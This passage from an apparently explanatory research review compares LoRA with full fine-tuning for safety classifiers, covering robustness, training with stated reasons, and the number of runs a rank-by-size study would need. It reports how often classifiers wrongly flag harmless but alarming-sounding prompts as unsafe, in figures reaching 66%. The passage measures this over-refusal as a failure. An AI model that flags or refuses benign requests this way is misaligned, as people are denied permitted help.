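One of the other tests does resemble a minority group. It consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, so a model that reacts to alarming words will flag them as unsafe. At the customary learning rates, the encoder flagged 37.9% of them after LoRA and 27.1% after full fine-tuning. LoRA was badly tuned at those rates, so the difference is weak evidence against it.

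The ranking on these prompts also changed with the training target. Alderete and colleagues trained a decoder of the same size to write either a verdict alone or a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason.

| Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 45.7% |
| Verdict and reason | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The model writes the reason after the verdict, so it can't use the reason to work out the answer. The reason only changes what the model learns in training. On ordinary test prompts, writing reasons raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed its gap with full fine-tuning. Writing a sentence of the same length with no content did not help.

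The training objective also affects robustness. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-learning methods. It found that the preference methods could be more robust on mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depend on a long context.

### Rank, model size and the worst group

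No one appears to have published a study that varies both LoRA rank and model size and measures worst-group accuracy. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* perhaps comes closest, since it varies the rank, uses several models and covers under-represented groups, but a group can be under-represented without a known shortcut failing for it. FiLoRA varies model size at a single rank, while Alderete and colleagues keep both fixed.

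Such a study would take many training runs, because each combination of model size and fine-tuning setup needs its own learning rate. Under the usual scaling, $\alpha/r$, doubling the rank $r$ while keeping $\alpha$ fixed halves the multiplier on the LoRA update. If all ranks were trained at the same learning rate, a trend with rank could therefore come from the size of the training steps. Testing four ranks and full fine-tuning on four model sizes, with six learning rates and five seeds each, would take $5 \times 4 \times 6 \times 5 = 600$ runs per dataset.
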